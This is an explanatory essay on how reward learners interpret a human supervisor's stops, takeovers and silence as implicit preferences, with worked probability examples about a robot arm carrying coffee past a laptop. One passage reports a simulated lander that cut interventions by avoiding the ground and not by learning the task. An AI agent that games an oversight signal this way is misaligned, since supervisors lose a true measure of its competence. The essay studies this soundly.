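# Stop Commands and Non-Intervention as Implicit Comparisons

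## Stops, takeovers and silence: what is observed and what is not

A person supervising a robot or software agent can stop it, take over from it, or leave it alone while it acts. Researchers in reward learning, the part of machine learning that tries to work out what people want from how they behave, treat each of these responses as evidence. They usually interpret the response as a preference between what the agent was about to do and some alternative. This preference is called an implicit comparison because nobody asked the supervisor to compare anything. Unlike in an ordinary comparison, at least one of the two options never happens.

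Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee to a spot on a table, and a laptop lies on the straight path there. The arm has planned ten time steps along that path. At step four, shortly before the mug passes over the keyboard, the supervisor standing beside the arm may act. If she presses the stop button, the arm holds the mug where it is for the remaining six steps. If she does nothing, the arm carries on across the laptop. She can also take hold of the arm and guide it around the laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, in which a robot arm carried a cup over a laptop and ten participants were asked to guide it clear.

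A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that the agent has carried out or only planned. The continuation is what the agent would have done from this moment if nobody had intervened, and the freeze is the alternative in which it stays where it is for the remaining time. A stop is a command that halts the agent without showing it what to do instead. In a takeover, the supervisor halts the agent and then steers it. Silence means that the supervisor could have intervened but did not.

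| Response at step four | Continuation: the mug crosses the laptop | Freeze: the arm holds still for six steps | The supervisor's own path round the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | does not happen | happens | does not happen |
| Silence | happens | does not happen | does not happen |
| Takeover | does not happen | does not happen | happens |

If the supervisor stops the arm, nobody finds out whether it would have spilled coffee on the keyboard or cleared the laptop without spilling. If she stays silent, the crossing is observed, but the halt she could have ordered is not. A takeover leaves the most detailed record because it includes the path she steered herself, though the crossing she prevented can still only be guessed at.

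### Reward learning and the pairwise comparison

A reward function scores trajectories numerically to represent what the supervisor wants. Because such a function is difficult to write by hand, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, ask how a robot could infer it from human behaviour. Losey and colleagues use a common form, a weighted sum of task features, such as the cup's height above the table, minus a penalty for the human's effort. The robot knows the features, but only the person knows the weights.

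A toy version of the mug example scores each path as its speed plus *w* times its exposure of the laptop, where the weight *w* is negative if the supervisor cares about the laptop. The straight path has speed 1 and exposure 1, so it scores 1 + *w*. A detour has speed 0.7 and exposure 0, so it scores 0.7 for any *w*. The detour therefore scores higher when *w* is below −0.3.

In a pairwise comparison, the person sees both trajectories and picks the one she prefers. If she picks the detour and never makes mistakes, the learner can rule out every value of *w* above −0.3. Comparisons work in much the same way with more than one weight. Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison as a flat cut through the space of candidate reward functions that leaves only the candidates on one side. Since people do make mistakes, many methods make the candidates on the other side less probable instead of ruling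 them out.

Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that choosing between two trajectories is often easier than demonstrating a task, but each answer carries little information, so the robot may need a great many answers. Stops and silences look attractive by contrast because people produce them anyway while supervising a machine, without being asked extra questions.

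A learner that relies on stops doesn't choose which options the person compares. Someone who runs a pairwise comparison knows which two trajectories the person saw and that she was answering a question about them. With a stop, the learner has to assume what the alternative was. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, assume that the supervisor chose the freeze over the continuation.

### How much one observation is worth

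Bayesian updating is the standard tool for turning an uncertain sign into a belief. Suppose a farmer keeps a dog next to the henhouse, and a fox comes one night in ten. The dog barks with probability 0.8 on nights when a fox comes and 0.04 on nights when none does.

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. For a bark the ratio is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20 in favour of a fox. Bayes' rule, in the form most convenient here, is

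odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a fox start at 1 to 9. A bark raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. A quiet night is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.96, or roughly 0.21, which lowers the probability of a fox from 10% to a little over 2%.

Suppose the farmer replaces this dog with a heavy sleeper that barks an eighth as often on either kind of night, with probability 0.1 when there is a fox and 0.005 when there is none. A bark still has a ratio of 20 and still raises the probability of a fox to 69%. Quiet is now very weak evidence that there is no fox, because the heavy sleeper is quiet on almost every night, whether or not there is one. Its ratio is 0.9 / 0.995, about 0.90, which leaves the probability of a fox at 9%, hardly lower than it was to begin with.

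For the mug, the hypotheses are values of *w* and the observation is whatever the supervisor did at step four. The learner calculates how probable that response would be for a person with each value of *w*, and shifts its belief towards the values that make the response more probable. Bıyık writes the update for pairwise comparisons in the same way, as a prior belief multiplied by the probability of each answer the person gave. Stops and silences fit the same rule, but their probabilities are much harder to determine, partly because a silent supervisor may be content or may have looked away.

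### Three questions about a missing alternative

Anyone who uses a stop or a silence as a comparison has to determine whether the person was comparing anything, which options she compared, and how far her judgment applies beyond that moment.

A robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can infer the wrong preferences. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. They also simulated a person showing a robot a route through a grid containing lava. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those ran through some lava. The robot assumed that she had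 also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava altogether but did not end at the goal, so it badly misjudged what she wanted. In their worst class of cases, the robot's beliefs move towards the opposite of the truth. These experiments used demonstrations by simulated humans, not stops, but the same concern applies to stops because the options behind them are just as invisible. For example, the supervisor at step four may have pictured a spill that the arm's plan did not contain.

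The learner can also get the options right but be unable to represent what the person judged them by. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a coffee mug upright, when the robot can learn only about distance from the table. A standard learner changes its estimate of how much the person cares about that distance, and the arm starts to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the push, and learn little when none does. They concede that this will sometimes fail, because a push made for an unmodelled reason can look like a slightly clumsy push made for a modelled one.

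A person's silence may also involve no comparison at all. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that when people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were already good enough, and they build a learning method on that signal. This argument applies only if the person did choose. In his overview of this line of work, Bıyık writes that silence is informative as long as the robot knows that the human had the chance to step in. Even an attentive supervisor may let a mediocre path go by because intervening takes effort, so Korkmaz and Bıyık include a cost of intervening in their model.

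Stops raise the same doubt, though less strongly, because a supervisor can press the button for an unrelated reason, such as a phone ringing. People who act on purpose may also change more than they intended. Losey and colleagues describe users who try to push the cup closer to the table and accidentally tilt it. In a simulation, they compared a robot that learned from every aspect of such a push with one that learned only from the feature the push had changed most. The simulated person corrected the first robot during 5.24 time steps on average and the second during 3.56.

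The older approach in robotics assumes that a person's correction has no bearing on the rest of the task. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for physical contact, a robot arm treats a push as a disturbance. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to its original path when they let go. Losey and colleagues compared such an arm with one that used the push to learn about the reward function and replanned the rest of the task. Participants used less force and spent less time interacting with the arm that learned. They rated how well it understood them at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.70 for the other arm, but did not find it any more predictable.

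So it is useful to apply a correction beyond the state where the person gave it, but it is hard to know how far. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) sets this distance with a number called the preference horizon, *L*. When a person takes over, the method predicts the states the agent would have reached next and assumes that she would have preferred her own action to the agent's in each of the first *L* of them. If *L* is too small, the correction doesn't cover dangerous states further along the path. If it is too large, the method applies her correction in states where she would have done something else, for example by still favoring a swerve to the left once the mug is past the laptop.

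What the person did earlier also matters. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives an example in which two robot arms carry a grocery bag towards an obstacle. The person pushes one arm away from the obstacle, which also moves it closer to the other arm. A robot that interprets this push in isolation will learn that she wants to squeeze the bag. It needs the whole sequence of corrections to learn that she wants the bag held properly and kept away from the obstacle.

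### The kinds of evidence

Research on these questions includes formal models, simulations, learning systems and studies of people, which do not all support the same kinds of claims. A formal model shows what a stop or a silence would imply if the supervisor chose in a certain way, but not that anyone actually chooses that way.

The great advantage of simulations is that the researcher wrote the true reward function and can check whether the learner recovered it. Their weakness is the simulated supervisor, who in Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations decides when to intervene according to the same model of intervention that their method uses to learn from her. Good results there test the learning procedure, but only very weakly test the assumptions about people. Korkmaz and Bıyık also ran a study with human subjects.

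Learning systems that improve with real or simulated interventions provide practical evidence, but it matters what improved. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander whose supervisor stepped in whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method that learned only to avoid interventions did so by staying away from the ground. The number of stops can therefore fall even if the agent has not learned the task at all.

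Only studies of people can directly check whether supervisors stop, take over and keep quiet for the reasons the models assume. These studies tend to be small, and they often fix in advance the objective that a robot would have to infer. Losey and colleagues could not observe what their ten participants wanted, so they chose the objective themselves, showed everyone the desired trajectory, and told them to correct the robot towards it with as little interaction as possible. This let them score the robot's learning, but it also means the participants were following an instruction. Their situation differs from that of a person at home who sees a mug heading for her own laptop and has a moment to decide whether to bother intervening.

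## Reading a stop as a choice between continuing and freezing

Jeon and colleagues note that switching a robot off looks like a very sparse signal, and that earlier work had not explained how to learn a reward function from it. They start by considering what else the person could have done. A supervisor whose only control is a stop button can press it or do nothing. These two options form the choice set, meaning the options a model assumes the person was choosing among.

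A reward function scores trajectories, so each option also needs a rule, called a grounding, that maps it to a trajectory. Doing nothing maps to the path the agent had planned, and pressing the button maps to the path so far, followed by the freeze. In the mug example, both trajectories last ten steps and share the first four, so if rewards add up step by step, only the last six can make their totals differ. Jeon and colleagues took the idea from the off-switch game, a model in which a person can switch a robot off before its single action, and extended it to tasks with many steps.

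### The probability of a stop

Jeon and colleagues don't assume that the supervisor always picks the better option. They make the probability of an option grow exponentially with the reward of its trajectory, a rule known as Boltzmann rationality that psychologists and economists also use. With two options, this gives an S-shaped logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of freezing − reward of continuing)))

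The rationality coefficient β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, she presses the button half the time, whatever the arm is about to do.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann rule is the probability distribution that adds no further assumptions. They also show that each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This argument covers only a single choice, so it doesn't justify holding β fixed from one choice to the next, as learners commonly do.

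In a constructed example with β = 1, freezing is always worth 0 to the supervisor. Continuing is worth −4 if the laptop matters, and +2 if it doesn't, perhaps because it is broken, since the coffee then arrives. The probability of a stop is 1 / (1 + e^−4) = 0.982 in the first case and 1 / (1 + e^2) = 0.119 in the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8.2, and after a stop, a learner that started with even odds assigns 89% probability to the laptop mattering. Some doubt remains because, with β = 1, a supervisor who would prefer the arm to continue still presses the button about one time in eight.

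The strength of the conclusion depends heavily on β:

| β | P(stop) if the laptop matters | P(stop) if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it matters, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 8.2 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | 56 | 98% |

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. The learner therefore can't tell from a stop whether the supervisor is a careful person with mild preferences or a careless one with strong preferences. It has to get β from another source. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that setting β too high is more harmful than setting it too low.

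As β grows without limit, the person makes no mistakes, so a stop implies that the frozen trajectory is worth at least as much as the planned one. The learner can discard every reward function that violates this inequality. In the earlier toy version of the mug task, the straight path scored 1 + *w*, where *w* is the weight on the laptop's exposure, and a detour scored 0.7. Suppose a frozen arm scores 0, since it has neither speed nor exposure. A stop then implies that *w* is at most −1, while choosing the detour over the straight path implies only that *w* is at most −0.3. Someone with *w* = −0.5 would prefer the detour but wouldn't stop the arm, because she still prefers a risky delivery to none.

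Jeon and colleagues write that if a person switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that its plan had "a tragically low reward". Their formula supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the learner is unsure whether crossing the laptop is worth −4 or −10 to the supervisor. She stops the arm with probability 0.982 in the first case and 0.99995 in the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. The stop is therefore good evidence that continuing was worse than freezing, but almost no evidence about how much worse.

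### How much of the reward function a stop can reach

A stop can also teach the learner about fewer features than a comparison can. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, analyse the same stop model for perfectly reliable people and rewards that are weighted sums of features. One stop gives one flat cut through the candidate reward functions, as one comparison does. However, the cut can involve only features that occur on the planned path, because the frozen trajectory follows that path up to the halt and then stays in place. Stopping the mug before the laptop teaches the learner nothing about a glass vase at the other end of the table, whereas a comparison can if one of its two trajectories passes the vase.

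Larian and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate environments, unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward function further than unlimited stops. They also compared the types of feedback in a small grid world, with only five answers of each type. Demonstrations left the fewest candidate reward functions and stops left the most.

Stops work better when they happen in informative places. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues drew stops and comparisons at random and measured how much reward the resulting agent lost in layouts it had not seen. The agent lost less after learning from stops than from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered lava, while randomly drawn pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

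*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies emergency stops as supplementary feedback that can't produce a reward model by itself. That seems right for stops that arrive whenever something happens to go wrong, but stops alone can be enough in principle. Larian and colleagues came close to zero loss in unseen lava grids using only stops. They needed a simulated teacher that knew the true reward function and chose the grids. It used 12 different layouts on average, compared with 5.5 when it taught by demonstration.

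### Freezing and ending the episode

A frozen agent remains in the task and keeps receiving whatever reward its position earns. A stop therefore differs from the events that end episodes in many simulated tasks, after which no more reward arrives. Treating a stop as the end of an episode can completely change the inference drawn from it.

In the example with β = 1, suppose each of the six remaining steps earns an extra reward of 1. Where the laptop matters, the total reward for continuing rises from −4 to +2. The total for freezing rises from 0 to 6, because freezing also lasts six steps. The difference is still 4, so the probability of a stop is still 0.982. If the alternative to continuing is ending the episode, its total stays at 0 because no steps remain. Continuing is then better by 2, and the probability of a stop falls to 0.119.

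The likelihood ratio changes as well:

| Added to each remaining step | Likelihood ratio against a freeze | P(stop) against an ended episode, laptop matters | P(stop) against an ended episode, laptop does not matter | Likelihood ratio against an ended episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8.2 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 355 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 8.2 |
| −1 | 8.2 | 0.99995 | 0.982 | 1.02 |

The added constant has nothing to do with laptops. But if the learner treats the stop as the end of the episode, the constant determines whether the same button press is near-proof that the laptop matters or no evidence of it at all.

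Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that the constant cancels out when both trajectories have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each total. In one of their grid worlds, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. A learner can't tell from comparisons between segments of equal length which version the person has in mind. The same is true of stops interpreted as freezes, so the learner needs some other way to determine the constant if its task can end early.

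Knox and colleagues report that the standard method of learning from comparisons did catastrophically badly in grid worlds whose episodes could end early, with both real human and synthetic preferences, unless they corrected for the problem. For the same reason, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 comparisons with synthetic answers to each of its preference datasets in one set of experiments.

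Even careful work can mix the two interpretations. Larian and colleagues define the halted trajectory as having the same length as the planned one, but later describe a stop as a comparison with the path cut short. In their proof, the frozen state repeats forever, while the planned path ends at a fixed step. Their result about features still holds despite the mismatched lengths, but an added constant would no longer cancel.

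The right choice depends on what the supervisor expects to happen after she presses the button. If she expects the arm to hold the mug until the task's time is up, the freeze is the better model. If she expects a technician to reset the arm for a new trial, the stop is better modeled as the end of the episode. If she means to take the mug herself, neither model fits well.

### When freezing is dangerous

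Suppose a person supervises a car that is drifting towards the edge of its lane on a motorway. Continuing is worth −4 to her, but halting in front of fast traffic is worth −6. With β = 1, she stops the car with probability 0.119, even though she dislikes what it is doing. If she doesn't stop it, a learner that assumes halting is harmless will infer that she approves of the drift. If she does stop it, continuing probably looked worse to her than standing still in traffic, so the stop is stronger evidence against the drift than it would be in an empty car park.

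Some machines can't freeze. A humanoid robot that tries to hold its pose in mid-stride, for example, falls over. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a separate control policy that takes over after a stop command and tries to bring the robot to rest. Its developers trained it by triggering stops at random moments in simulated walking, and the policy receives no information about the robot's task. The system separately estimates whether a stop is still feasible.

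For such a robot, pressing stop can lead to several outcomes, including falls. Jeon and colleagues' formalism allows an option to map to a probability distribution over trajectories, which the learner scores by its average reward. If a stop leaves the humanoid standing (reward 0) with probability 0.8 and makes it fall (reward −10) with probability 0.2, then stopping is worth −2 on average. A supervisor who values continuing at −4 would then press the button with probability 0.881, compared with 0.982 if stopping never caused a fall.

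Even in the mug example, the inference goes wrong if the supervisor reacts one step late. The earlier numbers can be split into steps. Each step of movement adds ⅓, and each step above the laptop subtracts 3 if the laptop matters. The laptop lies under steps five and six. Continuing from step four is worth 2 if the laptop doesn't matter and 2 − 6 = −4 if it does, as before.

Now she presses the button after step five, with the mug hanging over the keyboard. Freezing would keep the mug above the laptop for five more steps, for a total of −15. Continuing would mean one more step above it and then a clear table, for a total of about −1.3. Under the formula, a person who cares about the laptop would press the button here about once in a million times, while a person who doesn't care would press it with probability 0.16. The learner therefore infers, with near certainty, that her laptop doesn't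 matter to her. Almost anyone watching would conclude the opposite, because she presumably pressed the button so that she could move the mug away, not to leave it there for five more steps.

### When the supervisor also chooses the moment

Jeon and colleagues model the choice of whether to stop at a given moment. Ghosal and colleagues use a larger choice set, in which the person sees the whole planned trajectory and picks a stopping time from all the possible ones, including the end. Each option is the trajectory up to the chosen time, when the episode ends. The probability of each stopping time is proportional to exp(β × the reward collected by then). Because this is the ended-episode interpretation, adding a constant to the reward at every step would change the results.

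The ten-step mug path gives eleven options, from stopping before the first step to letting the arm finish. With the same step rewards and β = 1, some of the probabilities are:

| The arm stops after | Probability if the laptop matters | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio for "it matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0.335 | 0.039 | 8.5 |
| Step 5 | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.42 |
| Step 6 | 0.0016 | 0.077 | 0.02 |
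| Step 10 (no stop) | 0.0061 | 0.291 | 0.02 |

Stopping the arm before it reaches the laptop is good evidence that the person cares about the laptop. Stopping it halfway across is mild evidence that they don't, because a careful person who had seen the plan would have stopped it sooner. After step six the damage is done, so stopping then is as much evidence against caring about the laptop as never stopping.

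The timing of the stop also helps locate the fault. If a perfectly reliable supervisor chose between continuing and freezing at step four, her stop shows only that the six remaining steps, taken together, are no better than a freeze. Her objection could be to step nine. If she could have chosen any stopping time and picked step four, then running longer, even by one step, would not have been worth more, so step five on its own has no positive value. Stopping earlier would not have been worth more either, so the movement up to step four was acceptable to her.

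This extra information depends on the assumption that she studied the plan in advance. *MAVRL* (2026) instead models a stop as a response to what the agent has already done. At each step, the probability that the person stops the agent, given that she hasn't yet, depends on how suboptimal the trajectory has been so far. If that probability rises as faults accumulate, a stop halfway across the laptop will tend to be evidence that the laptop matters, whereas under Ghosal and colleagues' model the same late stop is evidence that it doesn't. Real supervisors probably both look ahead and react to what has happened, and what they foresee may differ from what the agent had planned.

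### Takeovers, and choosing a stop over a correction

In a takeover, the supervisor supplies the alternative herself. The simplest interpretation is that she prefers her corrected path to the planned one. Jeon and colleagues call this an "improvement", and Larian and colleagues also use it. In the toy version, guiding the mug around the laptop therefore gives the learner the same information as choosing the detour in a pairwise comparison. This interpretation doesn't assume that her path is the best one available, which is sensible because a robot arm is hard to guide by hand.

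Jeon and colleagues also describe a more demanding model of physical corrections, in which the choice set contains every push the person could have given at that moment. The grounding spreads each push smoothly over the rest of the path and keeps the start and end points fixed. If the person is perfectly reliable, her push must be at least as good as every other possible push, so a single correction produces many inequalities. But all of these paths end at the same goal, so the correction doesn't show how much she wants the agent to reach it. A stop can show this, because a frozen agent may never arrive.

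The usual way to combine several responses is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Two stops in the mug example would give 8.2 × 8.2, or about 68, and raise the belief from 50% to 98.5%. Multiplying is valid if the responses are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when the person can choose which type of feedback to give. If she has both a stop button and a way to steer the agent, then by stopping it she has also decided not to steer it. They call this decision the meta-choice.

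They model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback, then a particular response of that type. Each type is worth the average reward of the trajectories she would produce with it, allowing for her mistakes. The probability that she picks a type follows the same exponential rule as before, with its own rationality coefficient, β₀. With separate coefficients, the model can represent someone who is good at picking the right kind of intervention but clumsy at pushing a heavy arm.

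Suppose the laptop certainly matters and the only way around it passes close to a monitor. The learner doesn't know whether the supervisor minds having coffee near the monitor. Guiding the arm is worth +1 if she doesn't mind and −3 if she does, while freezing is worth 0 and continuing −4 either way. A learner that compares only freezing with continuing learns nothing about the monitor from her stop, because the stop is equally likely under both hypotheses. But with β₀ = 1, and ignoring mistakes in the second stage, she picks the button over guiding the arm with probability 0.269 if she doesn't mind and 0.953 if she does. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, which raises the probability that she minds from 50% to 78%. A learner that also considers guiding the arm can therefore learn about a place that wasn't on the planned path.

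Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. The reward function had two features, one for the goal and one for lava, and the simulated person could turn the robot off or correct its path. They compared a naive learner, which used only the response it received, with one that also considered the type of feedback the person did not choose. They varied β₀ and the position of the lava, and measured how much reward each learner lost in new grids.

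In one layout every available correction went through lava, so turning the robot off was the best response. There, the learner that modelled the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad than the naive learner did. In the other layout a correction was the best response, and the person's choice not to turn the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered to her. The two learners did equally well at β₀ = 0, where the person picks a type of feedback at random, and the advantage of modelling the meta-choice grew as β₀ rose.

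The simulated person followed the same two-stage formula that the successful learner used, so the experiment shows how much information the meta-choice would carry if people made it this way. Jeon and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the learner the wrong β₀, averaging over 50 randomly drawn reward functions. When the person chose between types of feedback with some care, the wrong value changed the learner's beliefs very little. When she chose at random and the learner assumed she hadn't, its beliefs ended up far from correct and it lost a lot of reward. They advise dropping that assumption for people who seem bad at choosing between types of feedback.

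A supervisor can also prefer the button for reasons unrelated to the robot's path. For example, the button may be within reach, while guiding the arm would mean getting up. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the model, but their experiment leaves it out. Without effort in the model, the learner in the monitor example would treat the supervisor's reluctance to get up as evidence that she wants coffee kept away from the monitor.

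## Which continuation the person rejected

The stop models described so far compare the freeze with the path the arm had planned. A supervisor standing beside the arm usually can't see that plan. She sees a mug moving towards her laptop and presses the button because of what she pictures happening next.

"The continuation" can therefore mean three things. The planned continuation is the path stored in the arm's memory when it stopped. The expected continuation is the one the supervisor imagined. The actual continuation is what would have happened if she had left the arm alone, including events that she did not foresee and the plan did not include, such as the gripper slipping. After a stop, an engineer can read the plan from a log and ask the supervisor what she expected. There is no record of the actual continuation, but a simulation or a repeat run may give a good estimate of it.

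Jeon and colleagues use the planned continuation in their model of stops. In the same paper, they use an expected one to model people who reward or punish a robot for what it has done. Experiments had found that people give this feedback relative to their expectations, so they interpret punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person expected over the one the robot carried out. In both cases the expected path is one the person imagines, although with a stop it is the path she wants to prevent.

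The distinction doesn't matter if the supervisor expects exactly what the arm has planned. That is plausible for a machine that repeats one route all day, or one whose movements make its plan easy to infer, but much less plausible for a robot that has just replanned.

### A stop that teaches the opposite

Suppose a built-in collision rule makes the arm plan a detour around the laptop. The detour shares its first four steps with the straight path, so at step four the supervisor can't tell which one the arm will take. She fears it will take the straight path, so she presses stop.

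The learner considers two hypotheses and starts with even odds. Either the laptop matters to her, or it doesn't and she dislikes detours, perhaps because they make her wait for her coffee. The three trajectories are worth the following amounts to her:

| Hypothesis | Freeze | Detour (planned) | Straight path (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop matters | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| She dislikes detours | 0 | −3 | +2 |

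A learner that uses the logistic stop model with β = 1 and compares the freeze with its own plan gets a stop probability of 0.269 if the laptop matters and 0.953 if she dislikes detours. The stop then favours "dislikes detours" by about 3.5 to 1, which raises the probability of that hypothesis to 78%. If the learner knew that she had the straight path in mind, the stop probabilities would be 0.982 and 0.119, as before, and the stop would favour "the laptop matters" by about 8.2 to 1.

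The mistake can change what the arm does next. If the learner is 78% confident that she dislikes detours, the straight path has an average reward of 0.78 × 2 − 0.22 × 4 = 0.68, compared with 0 for the freeze and −2.12 for the detour. A learner that picks the option with the highest average reward will now carry the coffee straight across the laptop.

More data of the same kind makes the inference worse. If the arm plans the detour three times and she stops it each time for the same reason, a learner that multiplies the likelihood ratios favours "dislikes detours" by about 44 to 1.

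The learner could instead admit that it doesn't know what she expected. Let *q* be the probability that she expected the planned detour, with 1 − *q* left for the straight path. The chance of a stop under each hypothesis is then a weighted average of the two chances above:

| *q* | P(stop) if the laptop matters | P(stop) if she dislikes detours | What the stop favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.953 | dislikes detours, 3.5 to 1 |
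| 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.869 | dislikes detours, 2.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.536 | laptop matters, 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.203 | laptop matters, 4.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.119 | laptop matters, 8.2 to 1 |

At *q* = 0.56, the stop carries no information about which hypothesis is true. So the learner needs a decent estimate of what she expected before it can tell which hypothesis the stop supports, and the button press alone doesn't provide that estimate.

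The supervisor may herself be unsure which path the robot will take. If she thinks the two paths equally likely, continuing is worth −1.5 to her on average if the laptop matters and −0.5 if she dislikes detours. Her stop probabilities are then 0.818 and 0.622, so the stop favours "the laptop matters" by only 1.3 to 1. Not knowing what the robot will do is a good reason to stop it, but a stop made for that reason gives the learner very little evidence about whether the laptop matters.

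### Assuming the wrong options

The learner in this example has the right options, pressing the button or not, but attaches the wrong trajectory to one of them. In terms of trajectories, it infers that she chose between a freeze and a detour, when she actually chose between a freeze and the straight path. Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error choice set misspecification. Their work, introduced earlier with the flashy peanuts example, also measures how much damage different versions of the error do.

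They sort the errors by two properties. One is whether the best option overall was available to the person or only existed in the robot's assumptions. The other is whether the robot's assumed set of options falls within the person's real set, contains it, or only partly overlaps with it. They simulated 24 cases of each possible combination in grids with lava and measured regret, the reward a robot lost compared with one that drew its conclusions from the correct choice set.

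The median regret was zero for every combination, because the wrong belief often led to the same behaviour as the right one. But mean regret was 0.228 when the robot's set contained every option the person had considered plus a better one she hadn't. It was 2.059 when the sets partly overlapped and only the robot's set contained the best option, and the worst single case reached 24.7.

That last combination is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. The robot must then infer that she likes whatever makes that option bad. This happens in the mug example, where the learner believes the supervisor's only choices were freezing (0) and the detour (+1), and freezing is the worse of the two for a supervisor who cares about the laptop.

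Freedman and colleagues point out that the robot can easily detect the error if the person picks an option its model had ruled out, and that it should then fall back on a safe policy. A stop never reveals the error this way, because freezing is in every version of the choice set.

They also prove that wrong choice sets do no harm on average if swapping the robot's set with the person's gives an equally likely case, and if the person gives the same feedback whichever set she has. Stops fail the second condition, because a supervisor who cares about the laptop will usually stop an arm she expects to cross it and usually leave alone one she expects to take a detour.

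Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a large choice set, which helps in the mug example. If the learner assumes that she chose among the freeze, the detour and the straight path, it calculates that she would freeze the arm with probability 0.27 if the laptop matters and 0.12 if she dislikes detours. The stop then favours "the laptop matters" by about 2.3 to 1, which is weaker than the correct 8.2 to 1 but in the same direction. The assumption is false, because a stop button doesn't let her choose between two paths, but it misleads the learner less than confidently assuming the wrong single path. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their choice sets at random, so it is unclear how well the suggestion works for real stops.

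### Beliefs about what comes next

A person who sees part of the agent's path correctly may still judge it by what she thinks will follow. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example from chess. Someone who prefers a sequence of moves that captures the opponent's queen probably does so because she thinks the capture will help her win, rather than for the capture itself.

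They also describe a robot in a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. Path A is short and heads left, away from the treasure. Path B takes twice as long and heads towards it. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer A. Suppose she is wrong about this. What a learner concludes from her choice depends on how it thinks she scored the two paths:

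| Score | What she adds up | What the learner makes of her mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | the rewards along the path | no beliefs in the model, so it has to treat them as part of the reward |
| Cumulative advantage | how far each action falls short of the best one available | may infer a large reward at the left edge |
| Bootstrapped return | the rewards along the path, plus her estimate of the reward still to come | can assign the mistake to her estimate |

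The bootstrapped return of a path that ends in state *s* is the sum of its rewards plus V(*s*), the person's estimate of future reward from *s*. The learner fits the reward function and V separately, so in principle it can learn what she wants even if her estimate is wrong.

A learner that leaves V out can rank two rewards in the wrong order. Suppose one action has reward 0 and leads to a state the person values at 1, while another has reward 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. Her totals are 1 and −0.5, so she tends to choose the first. If the learner sees this pair often enough, it assigns the first action the higher reward. More answers won't correct this error if they come from the same lopsided mix of pairs.

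Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and a V together reproduce all of a person's preferences between partial trajectories, the reward function alone ranks complete futures as she would. The theorem assumes she believes that the state a partial trajectory ends in has only a passing effect on the long run. This is an awkward fit for stops, since people often stop machines to prevent permanent damage, and a laptop full of coffee stays broken. (Adding fictitious states to the model rescues some cases that violate the assumption.)

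Separating goals from beliefs also takes a lot of data. In a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short paths to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both simulated people followed exactly the choice rule the learner assumed. A supervisor who stopped a robot arm ten times a day would take about four years to make 15,000 stops.

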